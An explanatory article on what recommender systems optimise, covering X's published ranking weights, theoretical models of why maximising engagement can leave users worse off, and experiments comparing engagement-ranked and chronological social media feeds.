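# What recommender systems optimise: engagement, conversion and the alternatives

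## What does a recommender system optimise?

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person. Social networks use recommenders to choose posts for a feed, video sites to choose the next video, shops to suggest products, and job boards to suggest vacancies. The collection is usually too large for anyone to look through, so the ranking largely determines what a person sees. The software ranks items by giving each one a score, and someone has to decide what the score should measure. The quantity that engineers build a system to maximise is called its objective function.

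Nobody can directly measure how much a person gets out of a post or a video, so designers use measurable proxies. The usual proxy is engagement, which means what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Many of these platforms started with a different method, often a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Instagram and Twitter moved to predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021.

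### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

The steps are easiest to follow at X, formerly Twitter, which publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August 2026 code with the help of AI, traces a single request through it. When a user opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts similar to those the user has responded to before. A machine-learning model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, such as how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or report it. A formula combines these predictions into one score. The software keeps the fifty highest-scoring posts, removes some of them in safety checks, and shows the user thirty-five.

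*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the 2025 version of the code, describes much the same sequence, with filters before and after the ranking and a final stage that mixes in advertisements.

### The value model

The formula that combines the predictions is the value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user will take one kind of action on this item, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the designers give that action. The other terms do the same for comments, shares and any other actions the model predicts.

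Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and gives post B 6% and 3%. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, so A ranks first. If the weight on comments rises to 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.06 + 0.45 = 0.51, so B ranks first, even though neither the user nor the predictions have changed. The order flips at a comment weight of 2, where both posts score 0.12. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number wouldn't change the order, because it depends only on the ratios between weights.

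The predictions in the sum can be tested against user behaviour. If the model gives each of a thousand posts a 10% chance of a like, users should like about a hundred of them. The weights can't be tested in the same way, because past behaviour can't show that a comment is worth fifteen likes unless someone first specifies what likes and comments are meant to achieve.

Recent technical work also leaves the weights in the final sum to people. *SurvEval* (2026) presents a ranking method that estimates clicks, watch time, likes and shares separately. During training, the method learns from the data how heavily to count each prediction task, giving noisier tasks less influence, but engineers enter the importance weights in the final sum by hand. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, concentrates on the summing step because a platform can easily change it.

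*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes linear weighting as common in industry and easy to interpret, but unable to capture preferences that depend on combinations of factors. For example, someone may enjoy a heated exchange with friends but dislike the same exchange with strangers, and a single weight on replies cannot express that difference. Production systems add fixes for such cases one at a time, and Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent adjustments on top of the basic weighted sum.

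### What can go into the score

Likes and comments are only one sort of signal. Cunningham and colleagues sort the measurements that platforms use into six kinds, which are the first six rows of the table below. Their paper covers content platforms, so a list that includes shops and job boards also has to include conversion.

| Signal | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user chooses to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
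| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item, the same for every viewer, with a clear good and bad end | Informativeness, toxicity, spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the whole experience, or a general attitude | Rating of the last session, well-being |
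| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, mute a term, "see less like this" |
| Conversion | A user completing the step the operator wants | Purchase, sign-up, job application |

The line between engagement and control depends on how they are defined. A like is evidence of a user's taste, but the paper counts it as engagement because other users can see it and because it does not directly set what appears in the feed, whereas blocking an account does. Conversion differs from engagement in whose goal it records, but it is formally just another action on an item. A shop can predict and weight purchases exactly as a social network predicts and weights clicks.

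A more practical difference is whether a signal describes an item or a user. Engagement, quality scores and item-level surveys describe a single item, so a platform can predict them for each item and put the predictions directly into the value model. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item-level surveys this way. Retention and user-level surveys describe a user over days or months. A single post has no retention rate, so a system that aims to increase retention needs an earlier, item-level signal to guide its ranking.

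Different signals also come from different people. A small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, and on most platforms only a few percent use any control beyond following accounts. Surveys usually go to a random sample, which makes the answers sparse but avoids overrepresenting these users.

### Four meanings of "maximise"

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement" or "maximises watch time". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can mean four different things, depending on where in the company the metric is used.

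The number a recommender system optimises can be the company's target, or topline objective, which is an aggregate such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. It can be a team's target over six to twelve months, which the team measures with a holdout experiment that withholds new features from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. It can also be what engineers look at in the one or two weeks of testing before they launch a change, typically clicks, views and some measure of quality. Finally, it can be a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

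These levels can diverge. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which demote clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A launch test would therefore have favoured removing terms that appeared to increase activity in the long holdout. A company in that position could truthfully say that it aims for long-term use while its week-to-week launch decisions work against that aim. Critics and defenders of the same company can both be right if they are describing different levels.

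Computing the formula from the company target means finding the weights that bring the most people back, which the workshop participants described as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Platforms therefore rely a good deal on judgement to set the weights. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations. Existing usage data gives more precise estimates, but unobserved differences between users and between sessions distort them.

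### A ranking formula in use

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned that platforms change their weights often, and noted that the published file had already changed once. X released a second version in January 2026, with a new prediction model and the same additive form. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* observed that the release lacked information about the training data and the final model. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release was of little use for understanding how X works.

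On 13 August 2026 X also published the weights it actually uses. The codebase grew to roughly 10 to 15 times its earlier size, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The figures below come from the fuller list in Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article in the Russian technology press.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
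|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing by the ordinary button | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
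| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, and with comments treated as replies, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10 and post B scores 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.18, so B ranks higher. If the model also predicts a 0.2% chance of a "not interested" tap for B and none for A, B loses about 0.086 and drops just below A. The 2023 code gave replies a weight of 13.5, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes, so the cut to 5 removed much of the advantage of posts that draw replies.

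Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Within a day or so, people had divided 234, the size of the negative weight on reports, by 0.5, the weight on likes, and were repeating that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today likewise presented the weights as points per action. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this misreading. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would barely affect the score without a very large weight. If a typical viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.012.

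A weight therefore reflects both how rare an action is and how much the company wants it. Copying a link counts forty times as much as a like in the formula, but X does not necessarily value it forty times as highly, because people presumably copy links far less often than they like posts.

The model scores each post separately, so the sum alone would let one prolific author take most of the top places. X corrects for this after computing the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step can raise a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and a further step spreads similar posts apart.

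Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait, or posts that provoke angry responses. People who replied angrily had been shown more such posts. X then gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" on posts by friends, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, in a statement carried by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The published code adds a bonus of 15 to the usual 5 when two users follow each other, so the increase is fourfold, not fifteenfold. Bier's statement is the only evidence for the size of the effect. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a single weight for all replies could not have favoured friends' posts in this way.

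X has kept changing the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, put the "not interested" weight at −55.72 and the like weight at 0.708 in early December 2026. On those figures, the penalty has grown since August, both in absolute terms and relative to the weight for a follow, which is still 4. But it has shrunk from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like, so the larger penalty doesn't mean that X has simply become stricter.

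Some questions also cannot be answered from the public code. X now labels posts written to solicit replies, and its description of the label implies that predicted replies add nothing to these posts' scores. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code. The release includes synthetic data instead of users' real histories, so outsiders can run the ranker but cannot reproduce anyone's feed. A list of weights describes only one of the four levels, and does not show which company target the weights serve or which test results led the engineers to choose them.

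Other companies disclose less. When Engadget reported on the January release, X was the only major social network to have opened any of its recommendation code. Cunningham and colleagues collected public statements from Meta, YouTube and LinkedIn, all from 2023 or earlier, which mostly list signals without their weights. For example, YouTube predicts how people would answer a survey about a video, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Some of the more specific information came from other sources. The paper cites a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article for Facebook's 2021 change that stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments and shares.

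## Why can more engagement leave users worse off?

A platform that published all its weights and aimed only to satisfy its users could still make them worse off by maximising engagement. The general reason is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar general form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

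Clicks are a reasonable guide to interest until a platform ranks by them. Publishers then have a reason to write headlines that attract clicks from people whom the article will disappoint. Ranking by clicks can also make them a worse guide even if nobody changes their behaviour. A post's predicted clicks depend partly on how much the reader will get out of it and partly on other things, such as a shocking picture. A system that picks the thirty-five posts with the most predicted clicks from a few thousand candidates will pick many in which those other things are unusually strong.

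According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting items more strictly by a proxy such as engagement keeps helping if exceptionally good items are more common than exceptionally large errors in the proxy. If the large errors are more common, stricter selection becomes useless and, in the worst cases, harmful.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this for incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine raises that objective as far as it can.

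In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is represented by a number, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective.

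Suppose a chronological feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. Shifting attention toward revenue and engagement quality, the two measured attributes, raises total utility at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the objective includes only the two measured attributes, so it is at 10 and can still rise. It peaks at about 14.1, when those two are at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. Total utility is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

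The loss stops there in this example, but it can be much larger. The theorem has two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set.) This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of the others. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. For any chosen level of utility, if that attribute can fall far enough, maximising the objective eventually takes utility below that level. This holds whichever attributes the designers left out and whichever optimisation method the machine uses.

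The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and a real platform, with its limited means, may still be at the stage where the total is rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that for a system with sufficiently constrained capabilities, some imperfect proxy will improve on the present situation, a companion result it calls Goldilocks' law. So we have reason to expect that ever better optimisation of a fixed formula will eventually stop helping, but we can't tell from the theorem alone whether a given platform has reached that point.

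Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain, but this is hard to do with attributes nobody has listed. The second is to revise the objective frequently, each time including the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. X's repeated changes to its weights somewhat resemble this. But the proof assumes that whoever revises the objective knows the current level of every attribute, including those that are hard to measure, and that the machine changes them slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

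### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) looks for a cause in users themselves, who may keep consuming something they would rather stop consuming. The platform in its model tries to maximise users' utility, not exploit them, but it can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

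The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and three numbers describe the content:

- Value, v, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants to continue.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without making a decision.

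A fourth number, W, is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. It has a probability of 1 − q of being done after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can only leave when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

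expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table applies the formulas to two kinds of content that differ only in moreishness. The inputs are illustrative, with W set at 1.

| | Salad | Chips |
|---|---|---|
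| Value, v | 2 | 2 |
| Span, q | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Items while the reflective self is interested | 5 | 5 |
| Items after it has had enough | 0.25 | 4 |
| Expected session length | 5.25 | 9 |
| Expected utility | 4.75 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length would choose the chips, which hold the user about 70% longer but provide about a fifth of the utility. If the platform kept raising moreishness, sessions would lengthen to 10 items at p = 0.83, where utility is zero, and beyond that point the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility. This would explain why someone can use an app heavily until the day they delete it.

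Increasing moreishness isn't always bad for users, because more moreish content may also be better. Suppose value rises by the same amount as moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero at p = 0.90, with sessions of 14.5 items. Session length increases throughout, so the platform can't tell from it when utility starts to fall.

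Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content gives users less utility than they could have had, it must be more moreish than the content that would serve them best, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. Their example of longer span and lower value is a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have done. This can happen without any lapse of self-control. With moreishness at zero, content with value v = 3 and span q = 0.5 gives a session of two items and a utility of 4, while content with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 gives five items and a utility of 2.5.

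Engagement is a good guide under two conditions: none of the available content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness never exceeds α, and value always lies within β of some figure v₀. With W at 1, the utility lost by maximising engagement is then at most

2β × (expected session length of the utility-maximising content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If v₀ = 2, α and β are both 0.05, and the best content gives five items and a utility of 5, then the loss is at most 0.61, or 12%. If α is 0.8 instead, the bound is above 8, more than the total utility of 5, so it guarantees nothing.

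Session lengths don't show whether a real feed is closer to chips or to salad, so finding out takes experiments. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some indirect tests. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect and leave, so if many leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

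The model does not specify which kind of content a platform's search will tend to find. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that it will tend to find the moreish kind. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour therefore learns them best, and the content it then shows produces more such reactions to learn from. Lerman offers this as a conceptual argument, without a theorem or new measurements.

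Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users don't form habits. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. Under a recommender that maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly fell into compulsive use, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Adding a second module that was rewarded when users avoided long sessions reduced compulsive use, but over time many users left altogether. Results were more stable when both modules learned from every interaction. The users were synthetic, so the simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent but is weak evidence of how common it is.

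### Losing out without a lapse of self-control

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who do not act on impulse. These users always choose the available option they value most, but more engagement can still leave them worse off.

On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone, say 1 on average, where doing something else is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few, with an average of zero over all users. If 1% of users love niche items, each one is worth 99 to them. Individual items vary at random around these figures. The platform doesn't know who the niche lovers are, and can find out only by showing niche items and seeing who picks them.

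Engagement here means that the user picks something. A user shown two popular items picks one 84% of the time. If a niche item replaces one of them, the figure drops to 76% for a typical user and rises to almost 100% for a niche lover. When only one user in a hundred is a niche lover, the swap lowers overall engagement on that visit, because the gain for that user is smaller than the combined loss for the other ninety-nine. The niche lover's greater enjoyment doesn't change this, since every pick counts the same. Besbes and colleagues prove that when niche lovers are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items.

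How rare users who love niche items must be for the theorem to apply depends on how far ahead the platform looks, because once it identifies such a user, that user engages more on every later visit. If 1% of users love niche items and the platform counts each visit at 99% of the one before, a short trial of niche items already gains at least as much engagement as it loses, so the theorem applies only to rarer tastes.

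The remedy is to test each user's taste despite the lost engagement. A method called PEAR first shows each user one popular and one niche item, and keeps an estimate of the chance that the user is a niche lover. When the estimate drops below its starting point, PEAR shows the user only popular items. If niche lovers are very rare, a single visit on which the user doesn't pick the niche item ends the trial, so a typical user sees the mixed page only about 1.1 times. The trial causes a small one-off loss of engagement, which matters less the more future visits the platform counts. If the platform counts only the present visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and average utility rises by 29.3%. If it counts each visit at 99% of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%.

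The size of that gain comes largely from the model's assumption that the rarer niche lovers are, the more each of them values a niche item. Their contribution to the average therefore does not shrink as their numbers fall. The typical user ends up slightly worse off. The direction of the result is more credible than the percentages. In simulations where the platform did not know the distribution of tastes, a fixed trial period could still raise utility substantially with little loss to a far-sighted platform. The conflict also disappears if the platform can tell who likes what without the losses of a trial. In the model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, better recommendations move users from a popular default to the title that suits them best, which raises engagement.

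### Temptation and the alternatives to the app

Engaging content can be bad for people, but recommending whatever is best for them can also fail, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

In their model, every item has some enrichment (its real value to the user) and some temptation (its immediate appeal). The user chooses between the recommended items and whatever else is available at the time, taking the option with the highest weighted average of enrichment and temptation. The table weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75, which is typical of the users in their simulations. The options are based on examples in the paper, and the scores are illustrative.

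| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Popular-science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling, off the platform | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Studying for an exam, off the platform | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If a platform offers only a lecture, someone who would otherwise gamble turns it down, gambles, and gets an enrichment of 0. If the platform offers a popular-science show, the same person watches it and gets 6. Adding a cat video to the page leaves them worse off, because they pick it over the show and get 1. In a model without temptation, an extra suggestion can't hurt, since the user can ignore it.

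The best recommendation is different for a student who would otherwise be studying. Studying is worth 9 to the student and the popular-science show is worth only 6, so the student is worse off if they watch the show. The lecture is a better recommendation because the student will decline it and go back to studying.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user might do instead. The proof assumes the platform knows the enrichment and temptation of every option and how likely each outside alternative is. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this policy beat four simpler ones, even when the platform had to estimate those quantities. Where the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking purely by enrichment because it kept users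 away from those alternatives.

They also tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films users saw recommended or clicked on, so they had to construct that data. They ran the comparison in a simulation built from their own estimates, so the test shows that the method works if the model is right. They note that the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

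Users can also try to correct the system themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this requires. Someone might open a music app at work to hear calm music, but listen for longer when it plays a favourite, distracting singer. If they listen to ten songs on average when offered the singer and four when offered calm music, an algorithm that maximises listening will choose the singer unless they refuse more than 60% of the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In Shirali's model, only people who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the rest get recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan. The "not interested" button on X is one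 example.

### Whose wishes count?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the reflective self's wishes are the user's actual wishes. Anwar and colleagues similarly define enrichment as what users genuinely want to optimise.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues on philosophical grounds for favouring the reflective self, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are wants, and second-order desires, which are wants about what to want. An addict who tries to quit and fails wants the drug but does not want to want it. On Frankfurt's view, the wish to quit is more truly the addict's own. Behaviour on a platform is a poor guide to second-order desires. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) describes a related standard, "considered preferences", meaning the choices people would make with adequate information,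 more options and enough self-control.

Psychologists have found, though, that some preferences form only when someone asks about them. Brown imagines an unhappy lawyer who realises she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer. A platform that tries to discover what its users want on reflection may therefore partly create the answer, and a differently worded question might have led to a different one.

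Critics can also object that this is paternalistic. Someone has to judge that science shows are enriching and cat videos are not, but after a bad day a person may want a cat video even on reflection. People are not good at making such choices for others. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports that in earlier experiments, people choosing for someone else tended to impose their own preferences and to believe that others shared them. Engineers who decide what counts as enriching could easily do the same.

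Anwar and colleagues reply that their system imposes no outside moral standard. It is meant to learn what users themselves value and help them get it, while leaving them free to choose something else. The researchers compare this to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's idea that institutions may guide people toward better choices as long as people remain free to refuse. They add that every recommender has to serve one self or the other, including one that ranks by clicks. Users could choose between the two systems at the start, and Anwar and colleagues expect that they would always choose the one that maximises enrichment.

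The argument about taking sides is sound. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) also holds that no method is value-neutral and that whose preferences should count is an open question. The prediction about what users would choose is weaker, because it assumes that the reflective self makes the opening choice. The reply also does little to address errors in the estimates. The method assumes that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, so someone who gives documentaries five stars because admiring them seems respectable would get more documentaries than they want, even on reflection.

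Three of the arguments don't depend on this dispute. The users in Besbes and colleagues' model have no inner conflict, and they end up worse off because the platform never learns what they like. The overlong instructional videos waste people's time without any such conflict, and the theorem about omitted attributes doesn't involve self-control at all. Someone who believes that people's choices always reveal what they want would still have to answer these arguments.

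For the cases that do involve an inner conflict, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences (their preferences about what they come to prefer), since people often consent to a system changing their tastes. Brown wants users to be able to control the recommender directly and see why it shows them each item, because unexplained recommendations can lead people to wrong conclusions about themselves.

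## What have experiments on social feeds found?

The models in the previous section show how ranking by engagement could leave users worse off, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers inside and outside the platforms have compared feeds ranked in different ways, usually by changing some people's feeds and leaving others alone. They have studied whether engagement ranking changes what people see, whether people want what it shows them, and whether it affects their attitudes or well-being. The effects are clearest on what people see and smallest on their attitudes and well-being.

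Most of the results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people or posts differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.5 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile, while a rise of 0.05 SD moves them to about the 52nd.

What people click in a feed depends partly on where the platform puts each post. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, had 370 Americans pick articles from randomly ordered lists of ten. They estimate that moving an article from the bottom to the top more than doubles its chance of a click. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%.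 But people judged the post no less relevant, trustworthy or well made, and they rarely named its position as a reason for their choice.

### What engagement ranking puts at the top

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of what engagement ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. The table gives the average differences between the two feeds.

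| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
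| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The chronological feed also reflects each user's choice of accounts, so that choice alone can't explain why the ranked feed showed angrier tweets. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case readers were misjudging the people who wrote them, and got similar results.

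*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first hundred posts in X's algorithmic feed with the first hundred in its chronological feed in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists, about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts.

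Researchers have found a similar pattern with a ranking they built themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned people to a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed modelled on those of X and Meta, or a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and extremely frequent posters. The engagement feed showed more toxic political content than the chronological one. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform about as much.

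Other experiments seem to contradict these. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in untrustworthy content at 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. They also cite a long-running experiment at Twitter in which users with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts.

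Much of the contradiction arises because the normal feeds at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter ranked posts using quality terms as well as engagement. A chronological feed removes both, so it can contain more junk even if engagement ranking by itself favours junk. The Facebook figure may also be unusual. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) notes that a temporary measure by the platform may have reduced untrustworthy content in the normal feed during the experiment.

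The chronological feed was worse in some respects, but not all. On Facebook it contained less uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. These results are a good reason not to treat a chronological feed as a neutral or problem-free alternative, but they don't show that engagement is a good objective.

### Do people want what they get?

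In the last two rows of Milli and colleagues' table, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, even though users in this survey said they wanted its political selections less. The theory of impulsive use would predict this, but we can't tell from the survey whether impulse was the cause.

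*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the broader question of whether the feed favours posts that express what its users care about. In autumn 2024 the researchers asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal freedom. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts by the accounts these people followed. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with how often the posts expressed them, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

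People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (a correlation of 0.30). But the values that X's algorithm was more likely to promote correlated negatively with people's own values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or reposted usually matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and those Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values on average. People often reply to argue. In X's 2023 code, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. This fits Bier's account of ragebait on X. However, Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and they had individual engagement data from only 149 people.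 X has also cut the weight on replies since 2023.

If people's survey answers differ from their clicks, a platform could rank by the answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, this selection contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political camps, and its tweets made readers happier.

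As a side effect, the selection showed readers fewer tweets by their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The selection also did no better than the engagement feed at improving how readers felt about the other side. A variant that ranked the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets higher sharply reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

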